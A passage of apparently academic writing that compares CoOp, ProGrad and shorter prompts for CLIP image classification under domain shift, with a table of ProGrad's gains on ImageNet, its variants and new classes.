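Under domain shift the same remedies help less, and part of the help has nothing to do with the shift. The experiments of Ding and colleagues allow a direct comparison, because they trained CoOp and ProGrad with the same settings on three encoders. ProGrad's gains over CoOp, in percentage points, were:

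| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.67 | +1.06 | +4.34 |
| ViT-B/32 | +0.26 | +1.01 | +3.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.53 | +1.01 | +2.47 |

The gain on the variants is about one point with every encoder. The gain on ImageNet is between a quarter and two thirds as large, so roughly half a point is specific to the shift.

Shortening the prompt is a much simpler remedy. In the 2021 experiments, cutting CoOp's prompt from 16 vectors to 4 raised its average on the variants by 0.97 points with ViT-B/16, without using zero-shot predictions. When both methods use 4 vectors, ProGrad beats CoOp on the variants with four shots but not with 16, where Yao and colleagues list ProGrad at 59.07% and CoOp at 59.28%. Limiting what a prompt can learn from photographs seems to help on other kinds of images. With 16 shots, having fewer numbers to fit may limit this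 about as well as ProGrad's restriction on the gradients does.

None of these remedies shows what the prompt learns from photographs that fails in other domains. LoCoOp targets a more specific cue, image backgrounds, but its detection of unknown classes still fell more under domain shift than zero-shot CLIP's did. A sharper test would remove one known cue from the training images, keep the prompt and the loss the same, and check whether the deficit on sketches disappears.
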